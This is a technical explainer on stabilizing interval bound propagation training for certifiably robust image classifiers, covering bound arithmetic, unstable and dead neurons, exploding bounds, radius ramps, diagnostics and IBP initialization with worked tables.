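# Stabilizing interval bound propagation training: initialization, batch normalization, warm-up and radius schedules

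## Interval bounds, certified accuracy and the phases of a training run

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method of training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a computer can prove that small changes to the input won't change their answers. IBP takes a box of possible images around each training image and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound on the value each neuron can reach anywhere in the box. The training loss depends on the worst output that these bounds allow. Mirman and colleagues first trained networks this way in 2018. The method became competitive when Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found settings under which it beat more elaborate techniques, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art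 methods of certified training (training for provable robustness).

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network misclassify it. All coordinates of the input may change at once, each independently and by at most a radius ε. For an image with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value move up or down by up to eight steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. The inputs allowed by the radius form a box around the original image, and a network is robust at that image if it gives the correct class everywhere in the box.

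Testing individual points in the box cannot establish this. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient of the loss to search for inputs that the network misclassifies, and it may miss them. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts, although an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two. Adversarial training, which trains on the inputs that such attacks find, therefore gives no guarantee. IBP bounds instead contain the output of every point in the box, along with some outputs that no point can produce.

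### Bounds for one layer at a time

Describe a box by its centre c and its half-width r, both vectors with one entry per neuron. At the input, c is the image and every entry of r is ε. An affine layer, which includes convolutions and fully connected layers, multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. It maps the box to

new centre = Wc + b, new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values enter because the worst case for a weighted sum pushes each input to whichever end of its interval suits the sign of its weight, so that the contributions add up and never cancel.

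The activation function ReLU, which returns max(0, h), never decreases as h grows, so we can bound its output by applying it to the two ends of the input interval. An interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same rule holds for other increasing activations such as tanh.

Propagating the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. On a small network for handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues timed ordinary training at 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) and IBP training at 3.5 seconds. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds per epoch, and another certified training method, based on a tighter relaxation, took two minutes.

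### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, and the radius is 0.1. It has two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and it outputs the first minus the second.

| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | [0.4, 0.6] |
| x2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | [0.1, 0.3] |
| x1 − x2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | [0.1, 0.5] |
| x1 + x2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | [0.5, 0.9] |
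| Output | −0.4 | 0.4 | [−0.8, 0.0] |

Both hidden intervals lie above zero, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output therefore equals (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x2 throughout the box, and its exact range is [−0.6, −0.2].

The IBP interval always contains the exact one, a property called soundness, but here it is twice as wide. To reach −0.8, the first hidden unit would have to be 0.1 while the second is 0.9, which requires x2 = 0.4, a value outside the box. Interval arithmetic includes such combinations because it keeps only the range of each hidden unit, not the units' shared dependence on the inputs.

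Suppose the classification is correct whenever the output is negative. The output never exceeds −0.2 in the box, so the classification is correct everywhere in it. IBP cannot prove this because its upper bound of 0.0 does not rule out a tie. With these weights, IBP can certify any radius below 0.1, although the network is robust for any radius below 0.2.

Where ReLU changes nothing, two layers with weights W1 and W2 have an exact output half-width of |W2W1|r, but IBP computes |W2||W1|r. The weights on x1 cancel in the exact expression, but IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents the cancellation. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes a tightness measure based on this comparison: the radius of the smallest correct box divided by the radius of the IBP box. In this example, the ratio is 0.2/0.4, or one half. In untrained networks, the ratio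 falls as depth and width increase, which is one reason large networks are hard to start training with IBP.

Training can remove much of this looseness, because the weights can change until little cancellation remains. Gowal and colleagues plotted the reachable outputs of a toy network against its IBP box. The box was very loose at the first step and tightened over 800 steps.

### Active, inactive and unstable neurons

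The bounds on a neuron's value before ReLU put it in one of three states. The neuron is active if both bounds are non-negative, in which case ReLU leaves its interval unchanged. It is inactive if both bounds are non-positive, in which case it outputs zero for every input in the box. It is unstable if the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, because some inputs in the box may activate it and others may not.

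The first hidden unit of the example can be in any of the three states, depending on x2. At x2 = 0.2 it is active, with an interval 0.4 wide. At x2 = 0.45 the interval is [−0.15, 0.25], so the unit is unstable and ReLU trims the interval to [0, 0.25]. At x2 = 0.8 the interval is [−0.5, −0.1], so the unit is inactive and its output interval has zero width. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bounds, but it loses whatever those neurons could have contributed to the classification. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) identified the incentive to switch neurons off as one of the two main obstacles to IBP training, along with bounds that explode at the start.

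IBP bounds are loose, so they also overstate how many neurons are unstable. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, compared the share of neurons that IBP counts as unstable with the share that switched across 50 points sampled from each box. For an IBP-trained network on small colour images, the two were close, at 1.26% by IBP and 0.97% by sampling. For a network trained with MTL-IBP, a newer method that mixes the certified loss with an adversarial one, they were 3.42% and 1.53%. Sampling can miss a switch, so the true share lies between the two figures.

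### The certified loss

A classifier's last layer produces one score, or logit, per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. IBP computes an interval for each logit. Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case logits from these intervals, taking the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. The certified loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on these logits. Cross-entropy rises when the true class's logit falls or another logit rises, so no input in the box can have a loss higher than the certified loss.

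Suppose the logits for an unperturbed image are 2.0 for the true class and 1.2 and −0.5 for two others. Its ordinary loss is about 0.43. If the IBP intervals are [1.0, 3.0], [0.5, 2.0] and [−1.0, 0.0], the worst-case logits are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.0, and the certified loss is about 1.41. The image is classified correctly, but IBP cannot certify it because the intervals allow the second class's logit to exceed the true class's.

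The classification depends on the difference between two logits, which is an affine function of the last hidden layer. Gowal and colleagues subtract the two rows of weights before propagating the bounds, which keeps the cancellation that bounding each logit separately would lose. This adds almost no computation, and in their tests it gave a small but consistent improvement.

They also mix the two losses:

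total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss.

The weight kappa (κ) sets how much the loss on unperturbed images counts in training. When the radius is zero, the box is a single point, so the two losses are equal and kappa has no effect.

### What certified accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the classification correct throughout the box. Many papers report standard error, which is 100% minus clean accuracy, and verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy.

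Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. The verifier that needs the least compute is IBP itself, which certifies an input when the true class scores highest even on the worst-case logits. Complete verification can certify inputs that IBP cannot. A common form, branch and bound, picks an unstable neuron and treats its "on" and "off" cases separately, since each case is closer to linear and has tighter bounds. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The problem is NP-hard, so in practice there is a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image, and an image that exceeds it counts as uncertified.

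How much this matters depends on the training method. Mao and colleagues verified the same networks in both ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at radius 2/255. Their comparison includes CROWN-IBP, which tightens the bounds with linear relaxations, and SABR, which propagates only a small box around an adversarial point.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified by IBP bounds (%) | Certified by complete verification (%) | Correct under attack (%) |
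|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The MTL-IBP network looked useless when evaluated with IBP bounds, but it was the best of the four under complete verification. SABR and MTL-IBP do less to tighten the full-size IBP box during training, so the box stays loose even where the network is robust. The last column is an upper bound on the accuracy any verifier could certify. For the IBP-trained network, certified accuracy is only 0.11 percentage points below accuracy under attack.

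The choice of verifier matters less for IBP-trained networks at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 55.88% with IBP bounds and 49.98% with a near-exact solver. At 8/255, the errors were 68.44% and 67.96%. Shi and colleagues certify with IBP bounds alone and compare their results with the 68.44% figure. Comparing verified errors across papers requires checking which verifier produced each one.

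Complete verification takes a long time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Lowering the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced the total to 208 hours and did not change the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

### The three phases of a run

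Training at the full radius from the first step tends to fail, so a run usually approaches it in three stages. The first is a clean warm-up, a few epochs on the ordinary loss with the radius at zero. The second is the ramp, in which the training radius increases from zero to its final value. The model then trains at that final radius for the remaining epochs, during which the learning rate usually drops twice. Shi and colleagues write the number of epochs in each stage as 1+80+79 for a 160-epoch CIFAR-10 run. On handwritten digits, they skip the clean warm-up and use 0+20+50.

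The final training radius can differ from the test radius. Gowal and colleagues trained with a radius of 0.2 for a test at 0.1 on handwritten digits, because they had found that larger training radii can generalize better.

The early phases of training have no standard names. Shi and colleagues use "warmup" for the clean epochs and the ramp together, while Mao and colleagues use it for the ramp alone. Kaulen and colleagues call the clean epochs "warm-up" and the rise of the radius "ramp-up". A "warmup of 80 epochs" can therefore describe quite different runs. From here on, "clean warm-up" means the epochs at radius zero and "ramp" means the epochs in which the radius rises, whatever the original paper calls them.

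### The standard tests

Most comparisons use five settings on three datasets. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet of somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets each contain 10,000 images, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 images. The figures below come from Mao and colleagues, who tuned IBP separately for each setting and certified with complete verification.

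| Dataset | Test radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, IBP (%) | Certified accuracy, IBP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.87 | 98.26 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.54 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27 | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96 | 26.77 | 19.82 |

All these numbers come from CNN-7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. Shi and colleagues' version has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, then a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and a final layer that outputs the logits. Every layer except the last has batch normalization and ReLU after it. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch of images. CNN-7 has more than ten million parameters, which is small by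 the standards of modern image recognition, but it is deep enough for loose bounds to compound from layer to layer.

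## Why an untreated run explodes or stalls, and how to tell which

In an untrained network, how fast the bounds widen from layer to layer depends on the size of the weights and the number of inputs to each neuron. Shi and colleagues derived this growth rate, which implies that CNN-7 with ordinary starting weights begins IBP training at a certified loss in the tens of thousands, compared with 2.3 for random guessing among ten classes. A different problem can appear as training lowers the loss. If the network narrows its bounds by switching off a whole layer, it gives the same output for every image.

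### How width grows from one layer to the next

Write Δ for the bound width of a neuron before ReLU and δ for its width after ReLU. The half-width rule for affine layers also holds for full widths:

Δᵢ = |Wᵢ| δᵢ₋₁.

Each neuron adds up n incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. The number n is the layer's fan-in, which for a convolution with k × k filters and c input channels is k²c. Untrained weights are random and independent of the widths that reach them, so the expected widths satisfy

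E[Δᵢ] = n · E|Wᵢ| · E[δᵢ₋₁].

ReLU then halves the expected width, provided the weights are symmetric about zero and the biases start at zero. Flipping the sign of all of a neuron's incoming weights moves its centre from c to −c but doesn't change its width, which depends only on the weights' absolute values. Every interval [l, u] therefore has an equally likely mirror image [−u, −l]. After ReLU, the two widths are max(0, u) − max(0, l) and max(0, −l) − max(0, −u). Since max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a for any number a, they add up to u − l, and their average is half the original width. For example, ReLU turns [−0.5, 1.5] into an interval of width 1.5 and its mirror image [−1.5, 0.5] into one of width 0.5, so the average width falls from 2 to 1.

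Combining the two steps gives

E[Δᵢ] / E[Δᵢ₋₁] = (n/2) · E|Wᵢ|.

Shi and colleagues call this ratio the difference gain. At a gain of 1, the expected width stays constant from layer to layer. Gains well above 1 compound across layers and make the width explode, while gains far below 1 can make the network's signals vanish. The halving argument works for intervals of any width, so the expected output width of an untrained network is proportional to the radius.

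### The product for CNN-7

By default, PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. The average absolute value is 1/(2√n), so the difference gain is √n/4. Most other standard schemes have larger gains. The table applies the formula to CNN-7 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 images.

| Layer | Fan-in n | Difference gain √n/4 | Expected width, as a multiple of the input width |
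|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 1.30 | 2.60 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 15.6 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 93.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 794 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 6,730 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 305,000 |

The product of the six gains is about 152,000. The last column is twice as large because the first layer receives the image directly, with no ReLU before it, so the halving does not apply and that layer's factor is √27/2, or 2.60. The fully connected layer contributes most because each of its 512 neurons takes all 32,768 values from the last convolution as input. Shi and colleagues also measured the gains over 100 random draws and obtained averages of 1.30, 6.00, 8.48 and 45.25 for the four different fan-ins.

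The output layer has a fan-in of 512 and multiplies the width by another 5.66, for a total of about 1.7 million. At a radius of 8/255 each input interval is 0.063 wide, so an average logit interval is about 108,000 wide. Values this large can overflow 16-bit floating point, whose largest finite value is 65,504. Training code for CIFAR-10 usually divides the pixels by a standard deviation of about 0.2, which makes every interval five times wider. Even without that division, the radius would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundred-thousandth of 8/255, for the untrained network's logit intervals to be one unit wide.

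### Why ordinary starting weights are too large for IBP

The same weights cause no explosion in an ordinary forward pass. There, a neuron adds n terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the size of the sum grows like √n, and weights of order 1/√n offset that growth. IBP adds n absolute values, which cannot cancel, so their sum grows like n, and the same weights leave a factor of order √n at each layer.

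Even a layer that preserves all lengths can widen IBP bounds. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* proves that bounds grow exponentially through a sequence of orthogonal maps, which only rotate or reflect their input. For example, if a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. IBP keeps only this box and rotates it again in the next layer. After eight such rotations, the original square is back where it started, but the IBP box is 16 times as wide.

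The exact region never gets larger, so all of the growth in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) is looseness. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) used expected widths to calculate the tightness ratio from the previous section for random weights. For two linear layers with d neurons between them, the ratio is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 when d is 500. It falls exponentially with depth, and their measurements on untrained CNN-7 networks followed the same pattern.

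The scale of the weights cancels out of this ratio. Smaller starting weights can therefore stop the widths from exploding, but they shrink the exact widths by the same factor, so the bounds stay just as loose in relative terms. Only training can tighten them. On a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao, Müller and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.803 after IBP training and 0.001 after adversarial training. A clean warm-up is unlikely to help either. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, reports that IBP bounds are very loose on both ordinarily trained and random networks.

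### What exploded bounds do to the first updates

IBP's worst-case margin between the true class and a rival class is the margin at the centre of the output box minus a half-width. In an untrained CNN-7 at full radius, the centre margin is small and the half-width is in the tens of thousands. The certified loss is therefore almost equal to the largest half-width, and nearly all of its gradient comes from that term. The half-width depends mainly on the absolute values of the weights and very little on what the image shows, so the first updates narrow the bounds but do almost nothing to help the network distinguish the classes. Gradient clipping limits the size of these updates but doesn't change their direction.

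Training narrows the bounds quickly, but they can still be very wide after several epochs. Shi and colleagues measured the width of the last layer's bounds relative to the input's in a CNN-7 with batch normalization and default initial weights. The logarithm of this ratio fell from 16.29 in the first epoch to 11.90 in the fourth. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio fell from about 12 million to about 150,000.

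Zhang and colleagues found that training on IBP bounds alone frequently diverges, and they blamed the loose bounds at the start. Their experiments on small networks support this. They trained ten architectures on MNIST at radius 0.4, with no ordinary loss mixed in, using either IBP or CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP has tighter bounds early in the ramp and gradually switches to pure IBP by its end.

| Verified error over ten small MNIST networks (%) | Best | Median | Worst |
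|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 16.72 | 18.89 | 37.42 |
| CROWN-IBP | 15.38 | 18.57 | 24.56 |

The medians are almost the same, but the worst CROWN-IBP network is nearly 13 percentage points better than the worst IBP network. The two methods differ only during the ramp, so the tighter early bounds seem mainly to have helped runs that would otherwise have trained poorly.

### Why training switches neurons off

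Shi and colleagues attribute the excess of inactive neurons in IBP-trained networks to those neurons' zero output width. The bound rules also imply a stronger claim about unstable neurons.

Widening a neuron's interval can never lower the certified loss, because IBP maps a larger box to a larger box at every later step. Now consider what happens to a neuron's output interval when its bias rises slightly:

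- If the neuron is unstable, its output interval is [0, u]. The upper end rises and the lower end stays at zero, so the interval widens. Gradient descent on the certified loss can therefore push the bias down or leave it alone, but never push it up.
- If the neuron is active, both ends rise together. The gradient can point either way, depending on whether the neuron helps the classification.
- If the neuron is inactive, both ends stay at zero and the gradient is zero.

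The unstable hidden unit in the previous section's small network has the interval [0, 0.25] after ReLU. Its worst-case contribution to the margin is 0 if it favours the correct class with weight 1, and −0.25 if it counts against that class with weight −1. While it is unstable, the unit can't increase the certified margin, whatever the sign of its weight.

According to Shi and colleagues, almost all neurons are unstable at the start of IBP training, so the certified loss initially pushes biases in only one direction. The ordinary loss depends on the neuron's value at the image itself. When that value is positive, the ordinary loss's gradient can raise the bias and counteract this push, even if the neuron's lower bound is negative. This is one reason to make kappa positive early in the ramp.

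A neuron that is inactive for one image but active for another still gets gradient from the second. A neuron is dead when it is inactive for every training image. Neither loss then passes any gradient to its weights or bias, since a neuron that is inactive throughout the box is also inactive at the image. Reducing the radius doesn't revive it, because with the same weights the smaller interval lies inside the old one. It can recover only if earlier layers change its inputs or if a larger radius makes it unstable again, in which case the certified loss pushes it back toward inactivity.

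CROWN-IBP's linear relaxation is exact for active neurons as well as inactive ones. Shi and colleagues found that, without a regularizer, it kept about 19% of neurons active, more than their own regularized IBP kept in the same setting. We would expect this if the surplus of inactive neurons comes from the way IBP bounds the other neurons.

### The constant-output solution

If every neuron in one layer is dead, the next layer receives only zeros, and everything after it depends only on biases and fixed weights. The logits are then the same for every image, and their intervals have zero width at any radius.

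With ten equally frequent classes, such a network minimizes its loss by giving each class a probability of one tenth. Its ordinary and certified losses are then both ln 10, or 2.303. In practice one logit will be slightly higher than the rest, so the network assigns every image to that class. It is right on 10% of the images, and IBP certifies all of these because the intervals have no width. Clean and verified error are therefore both 90%. For the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, the loss would be ln 200, or 5.298, and both errors would be 99.5%.

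A constant output is much worse than IBP can achieve on CIFAR-10, but it still greatly reduces a loss in the tens of thousands. It is also hard to escape, because no gradient reaches the layers below the dead one, and the weights directly above it get none either, since their inputs are zero. The later biases still get gradients, but these average to zero once the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies.

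This account of the end point is a derivation. Shi and colleagues write only that IBP training can diverge or get stuck at a "degenerate solution", and they don't give that solution's loss or error rates.

### What happens when the ramp is shorter

Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 with plain IBP at two ramp lengths, and the shorter ramp left more neurons inactive. They show this in a plot but give no percentages in the text, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

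The bias argument suggests why the speed of the ramp matters. As the radius grows, the intervals of active neurons widen, and neurons whose intervals reach below zero become unstable. From then on, the certified loss can only push their biases down. A slow ramp gives training time to adjust the weights so that the intervals shrink or move further above zero before the neurons become unstable. A fast ramp makes many neurons unstable at once.

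Ramp length also affects whether training converges at all. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on the IBP loss alone did not converge reliably across all architectures when the ramp was short. Wang, who also co-wrote the paper by Shi and colleagues, reports in *Towards Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Improvement of Certified Robust Training* (2022) that training without a slow ramp easily gets trapped in local minima. Wang also gives a convergence result for two-layer networks. If the network is wide enough and the radius small enough, gradient descent on the IBP loss very probably reaches zero robust error on the training set. For larger radii there is no such guarantee, even for very wide networks. The result doesn't cover a network as deep as CNN-7, but it is consistent with the experience that training is much easier to start at a small radius. Kaulen and colleagues note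 that the original IBP recipe needed hundreds of ramp epochs to keep training stable.

### Diagnosing a failed run

The first check is to propagate a box of any positive radius around each image in one batch through the untrained network, then divide the mean width at each layer by the input width. Without batch normalization, these ratios should be close to the products of the difference gains. If the ratio at the last hidden layer is in the hundreds of thousands, the run will start with exploded bounds.

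During training, log the following every few hundred steps:

- the mean bound width of each layer, divided by the input width so that changes in the radius don't obscure changes in the network
- the shares of active, inactive and unstable neurons in each layer, and the share that is inactive for every image in a large sample
- the clean loss and the certified loss, separately and before weighting by kappa
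- the gradient norm of each layer, before clipping

During the clean warm-up, the radius is zero, so all the interval widths are zero, and checking the bounds requires a separate pass with a small positive radius.

The table lists the signs to look for, where K is the number of classes. Signs marked with a dagger (†) follow from the derivations above, and the others come from Shi and colleagues.

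| Problem | Relative width | Neuron states | Losses | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploded bounds | Grows from layer to layer before the first update | Almost all unstable, and still so after many updates at a fixed radius† | Certified loss far above ln K, clean loss much lower† | Very large, above the clipping threshold at nearly every step† |
| Collapse into inactive neurons | Zero from one layer onward† | At least one layer entirely inactive† | Both close to ln K and almost equal† | Zero in the layers below the dead one† |
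| Ramp too fast | Falls while the radius is small, then stops falling or rises† | More inactive neurons than in a run with a slower ramp | Clean loss falls during the clean warm-up, then climbs towards ln K† | Jumps as the radius increases† |

Some of these signs can mislead on their own. Verified error can rise during a healthy ramp, as Shi and colleagues point out, because the task gets harder as the radius grows. A network can also have many inactive neurons without having collapsed. One CNN-7 that they trained without batch normalization ended with 90.57% of its neurons inactive, but its verified error was 69.91%, well below the 90% that a constant output would give. Narrow bounds are a good sign only if the logits still differ between images.

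Comparing clean and verified error distinguishes loose bounds from a collapse. A collapsed network gives the same output for every image, so both errors are about 90% on CIFAR-10. In one set of runs by Zhang and colleagues, on eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the median verified error was 75.59% but the worst was 97.93%. The network with the worst verified error had a clean error of 54.12%. It classified nearly half of the test images correctly, so it had not collapsed, and its bounds were probably too loose to certify those images.

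The derivations suggest three short tests to confirm a diagnosis. If the bounds have exploded, restarting the run with a radius a thousand times smaller should reduce the initial certified loss by about the same factor, as long as the loss stays well above ln K. To test for a collapse, one can compute the standard deviation of each logit over a batch of varied images; if every value is zero, the output is constant. To test for a ramp that is too fast, one can return to a checkpoint from just before the clean loss began to climb and hold the radius there for a few epochs. If the certified loss starts to fall again, training can continue from that point with a slower ramp. If it stays at ln K and one layer is entirely inactive, the run needs to resume from a checkpoint before that layer died, because a slower ramp won't reactivate it.

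## Setting the initial weights

The explosion of bounds begins before any training, so the first remedy is to change the starting weights. The difference gain, the expected factor by which bound width grows per layer, depends on these weights only through their average absolute value. Setting the gain to 1 gives

(n/2) · E|W| = 1, or E|W| = 2/n,

where n is the layer's fan-in. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a Gaussian with mean zero. Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation σ, so

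σ = √(2π)/n ≈ 2.507/n.

They call this IBP initialization. The Gaussian shape is a choice: uniform weights between −4/n and 4/n would also have a gain of 1.

A convolution with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels has n = 576, so σ is about 0.0044. Kaiming initialization, which Kaiming He and colleagues designed for ordinary ReLU networks, uses √(2/n), or about 0.059, which is 13.5 times as large. The ratio grows with fan-in because σ shrinks like 1/n and the Kaiming value like 1/√n. In CNN-7's large fully connected layer, which has 32,768 inputs, σ is 0.0000765 and the Kaiming value is 0.0078, or 102 times as large.

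CTRAIN, a library of certified training methods, implements the scheme in a few lines of code. Its *shi* module redraws each of the network's weight arrays with this standard deviation, except for one-dimensional arrays, such as the scale factors of batch normalization, and the last array in the list, which is normally the output layer. It also leaves the biases unchanged, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear* draws those uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Random biases don't affect the gain, because flipping the signs of a neuron's weights and bias together still produces the mirror-image interval that the halving argument relies on.

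One can check the initial weights by propagating a box through the untrained network with normalization removed. The mean width before ReLU should be about twice the input width at every hidden layer, because the first layer has no ReLU before it. Zero padding at the image borders lowers this mean slightly, since padded inputs have zero width.

With the output layer still at PyTorch's default, logit intervals at radius 8/255 then average about 0.7 in width, compared with about 108,000 when every layer has default weights. The certified loss starts at roughly 3.

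### Gains of the common schemes

Shi and colleagues measured the gain of six initialization schemes, averaging over 100 random draws for each of four fan-ins in CNN-7. The table lists their measurements next to formulas recomputed from (n/2) · E|W|.

| Name in the original table | Weights that match the measurements | Recomputed gain | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
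| Xavier (uniform) | Uniform, ±1/√n | √n/4 | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier (Gaussian) | σ = 1/√n | √(n/(2π)) | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Orthogonal | Rows are random unit vectors | about √(n/(2π)) | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming (Gaussian) | σ = √(2/n) | √(n/π) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Kaiming (uniform) | Uniform, ±√(6/n) | √(6n)/4 | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
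| IBP initialization | σ = √(2π)/n | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two rows need correcting. The original formula for Kaiming uniform weights, which Wang reprints, is √(3n)/4. It gives 10.39 at n = 576, but the measured gain is 14.70. The correct formula is √(6n)/4, which matches all four measurements to within sampling error.

The name "Xavier (uniform)" is also a problem. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio's 2010 rule draws weights uniformly within ±√(6/(fan-in + fan-out)), where fan-out is the corresponding count of outgoing connections. If the two counts are equal, the range is ±√(3/n) and the gain is √(3n)/4, the formula printed in the Kaiming row. The measured values instead fit the narrower range ±1/√n, which is PyTorch's default for its layers. The row is still useful because it describes what most people get if they don't choose an initialization, but PyTorch's Xavier function would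 produce larger gains in a layer with equal fan-in and fan-out.

The naming is confusing partly because PyTorch produces its default weights by calling its Kaiming-uniform function with a non-standard setting, which divides the usual range by √6. Mao and colleagues write that the adversarial training methods in CTBENCH start from "Kaiming uniform", which could mean either the textbook rule or PyTorch's default. Over six layers, the two differ by a factor of 216 in bound width. Readers can therefore reproduce a paper's starting bounds if it reports the standard deviation of the weights, but not if it only names the initialization.

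Shi and colleagues give no formula for orthogonal weights, but one exists for layers with at least as many inputs (n) as outputs. Each row of the weight matrix is a random unit vector, whose entries have an average absolute value of Γ(n/2)/(√π · Γ((n+1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function. Multiplying this by n/2 gives 2.09 at n = 27 and 72.22 at n = 32,768, which exactly match the measured values. For large n, the result is the same as for Gaussian weights with σ = 1/√n.

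According to Shi and colleagues, earlier IBP work by Gowal and colleagues used the orthogonal weights in this table, and work by Zhang and colleagues used the scheme in its first row. Orthogonal weights have about 1.6 times the default's gain in each layer, so the original IBP recipe started with even wider bounds than those calculated for the default.

### The cost to the clean signal

Small weights also shrink the values that an ordinary, unperturbed image produces. A neuron's value before ReLU is a sum of n terms with random signs, so its variance is nσ² times the mean square of its inputs. ReLU halves the mean square, because on average it sets half of the values to zero. From one layer to the next, the variance of the clean signal therefore changes by a factor of

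nσ²/2.

Kaiming initialization was designed to set this factor to 1. IBP initialization sets it to π/n, which is 0.0055 at n = 576, so each such layer reduces the signal's standard deviation to about 7% of its previous value. Shi and colleagues also note that the variance falls.

The table below shows the results of applying both rules to CNN-7 without biases or normalization. Widths are in multiples of the input width, and signals are standard deviations in multiples of the root-mean-square pixel value.

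| Layer | Width, Kaiming | Signal, Kaiming | Width, IBP | Signal, IBP | Width ÷ signal, either scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 5.9 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.48 | 4.1 |
| Convolution 2 | 79 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.036 | 56 |
| Convolution 3 | 1,080 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.0026 | 760 |
| Convolution 4 | 20,600 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.00014 | 14,600 |
| Convolution 5 | 394,000 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.0000072 | 279,000 |
| Fully connected | 40 million | 1.41 | 2 | 0.00000007 | 28 million |

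Kaiming weights keep the signal constant but make the bounds explode. With IBP weights, the bounds stay constant but the signal vanishes. For Gaussian weights of any scale, each layer widens the bounds relative to the signal by a factor of √(n/π), because σ cancels. The last column is therefore the same for both initializations. A single scale could keep both the signal and the bounds constant only if n were about 3.

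Before training, a network without normalization that starts from IBP weights gives almost the same logits for every image, and its clean loss is close to ln 10. Constant-output collapse has the same two signs, but the untrained network can be distinguished by its output intervals, which still have a positive width.

Random biases keep the neurons' values from vanishing, but the biases are the same for every image, so the differences between images still shrink. Batch normalization rescales the clean signal at every layer. Depending on its placement and the statistics it uses, it may also cancel the effect of the initialization.

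### What rescaling leaves unchanged

For a network without biases or normalization, the bound rules imply that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies every later value, and both ends of every later interval, by the same number. No signs change, so each neuron stays active, inactive or unstable as before, the network predicts the same class for each image, and IBP certifies the same images. Dividing each layer's Gaussian Kaiming weights by that layer's gain gives exactly the IBP initialization, so the two schemes differ only by this kind of rescaling.

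The initialization helps by reducing the loss, because cross-entropy depends on the size of the logits. A certified loss of about 3 stays well within the range of 16-bit numbers, and cross-entropy no longer depends almost entirely on the rival class with the widest bound. But within any one layer, the gradient of a given worst-case margin still points in the same direction as it did with larger weights. At full radius, the first updates therefore still do little except narrow the bounds, so smaller weights can't replace a gradual increase in the radius.

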